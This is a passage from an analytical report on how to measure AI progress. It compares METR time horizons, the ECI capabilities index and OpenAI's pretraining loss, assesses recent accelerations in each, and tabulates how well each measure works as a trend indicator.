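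All three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can use that check as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. So the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to grade. Because the three measures share this bias, they are also weaker evidence than three independent measures would be.

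A break in the trend of the industry's best results can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of notes, separates the ECI scores by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and since they led the field then, the whole frontier seemed to accelerate. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. Each company therefore had one acceleration of similar size, rather than the frontier accelerating twice to four times its old rate. Anthropic's may have come later because it scaled up the same kind of training later.

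If that is right, the second acceleration needs no new explanation, such as AI helping to develop its successors. It's difficult to be sure, because the answer depends on which models one includes. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew a chart of Anthropic's internal version of the index, which had recently been gaining about 29 points a year. The data fit a jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Without the jump, the same scores would imply a larger change of slope.

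The faster rate might also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that companies were quickly raising the compute for reinforcement learning from a low level toward the amount used for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Once the two were equal, the extra growth would stop, and the old trend would resume less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

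If time horizons had kept doubling every 207 days from GPT-4's 4 minutes in March 2023, they would have reached about 1 hour and 50 minutes in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes, which the old trend would have reached nearly ten months later. That lead is less than a year, so we can't tell from this model alone whether the acceleration was a one-off or a lasting change of rate. This rough calculation depends heavily on the estimate for GPT-4, which lies in the flat region.

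### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can be used to track AI without any tasks. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If those probabilities are 50%, 20% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.84. A lower loss means better predictions.

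In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge body of data. He wants companies to compare their loss and use it in shared safety standards.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026) for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the probability that models typically gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year, then by 17% a year.

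This break is striking partly because we would normally expect improvement to slow. Loss can't fall to zero, since nobody can predict every token of new code, and each further reduction usually takes much more compute than the last.

The slow period may be more unusual than the fast one that followed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. The big improvements began with GPT-5.3. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the computing capacity built up in the meantime.

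This catch-up explanation seems plausible to us, and it would make the sevenfold figure misleading, because the old rate includes the stall and so understates how fast loss normally falls. That could also explain how clearing a two-year backlog reduced loss as much in six months as three and a half years at the old rate would have. If catching up explains the whole break, loss should soon fall more slowly again.

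The record also partly supports Ge and colleagues. Their guess that base ability levelled off around 2024, while reasoning kept overall progress going, matches the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss. But they wrongly assumed that base ability had reached its ceiling when it levelled off.

Some of the break could come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the chart is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics aren't sure the chart corrects for this. Recent models may also train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them more capable in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little sign of this in models that anyone can download, whose losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly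 correlated.

### What loss leaves out

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to limit AI development. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, the second is that companies can change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

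The first objection matters most to anyone trying to follow a trend. The summary lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but only the third-highest ECI score. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. The leading models have gained about 16.6 points a year, so the equivalent of about 16 months of progress was not reflected in the loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning.

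Ivanov estimated how much progress, on average, doesn't show up in loss. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss and release dates. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, while the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year. So 52% of the pace of progress remained after he held loss constant, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. He isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' private models.

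Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how loss can be a poor measure of capability. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

We therefore can't treat a sevenfold acceleration in loss as a sevenfold acceleration in AI. The capability indices didn't break from their trends when loss did. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it wouldn't capture such differences.

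Comparisons between companies are even harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

### A longer record

Time-horizon data go back to 2019, and OpenAI's loss record goes back only to 2022. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) takes a longer view and finds roughly exponential growth in AI papers and patents over several decades, in chess ratings, and in results on image and language benchmarks. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the full period, while chess performance and the newer benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years.

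They also built an index from 8,858 combinations of a task and a data set. It rises when a model beats the record on one of them or when researchers introduce a new one. This avoids the 100% limit because new tests replace exhausted ones, but it also means the index partly measures how quickly researchers write tests.

To explain the slow growth of papers and patents, Douglas and Verstyuk treat research as a product of computing power K and the number of researchers L:

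output = A·K^0.2·L^0.8

The exponent of 0.2 comes from the share of research organisations' income that doesn't go to wages, not from a fit to the AI data. If computing power (K) doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output doubles every ten years, because K has to double five times for K^0.2 to double once.

Growth in this record has also been faster in recent years. Patents have doubled about as quickly as the benchmark index since 2012. The "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when funding fell and researchers lost confidence, don't stand out as slowdowns, but most of the data before 2000 come at ten-year intervals, which could easily hide one. Papers and patents also measure how much research people do, not how well the technology performs.

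### Which properties match

The table compares the main AI measures with unit costs on the four properties.

| Measure | Fixed unit | Unbounded scale | Stable test | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | Mostly, though products change | Yes | Yes | 15 years at the median, 79 at most |
| Percentage score | Yes, within one test | No, ends at 100% | Yes, until models master it | Often a few years or less |
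| Time horizon | Human time, but equal ratios aren't equally hard | In theory, but the longest tasks take about 30 hours | No, METR changed the tasks | 7 years |
| ECI | No, arbitrary points | Yes, if researchers keep adding harder tests | No, the mix of tests changes | 4 years |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, on one data set | No, it has an unknown floor | Yes, within one company | 4 years |

No AI measure has all four properties. The time horizon comes closest to a unit cost, since it has a natural unit and follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but METR can't extend it without new tasks. The ECI is easier to extend, but extending it makes it a stitched series like Nordhaus's index of computing, in which the test changes along with the technology.

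The most serious difference is that AI measures have short records. The time horizon has had one widely accepted change in its growth rate in about seven years. By the method we used for older technologies, that is compatible with a hazard anywhere between 0.3% and 77% a year, so we can't tell from AI's own history how often its trends break.

The direction of the breaks is clearer, since most were accelerations. Time horizons and the ECI both began to rise faster around 2024, Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, and OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026. The one clear slowdown was in OpenAI's loss, which stayed flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The time horizon grew faster during those years because reasoning models more than made up for stalled pretraining, so a forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress.
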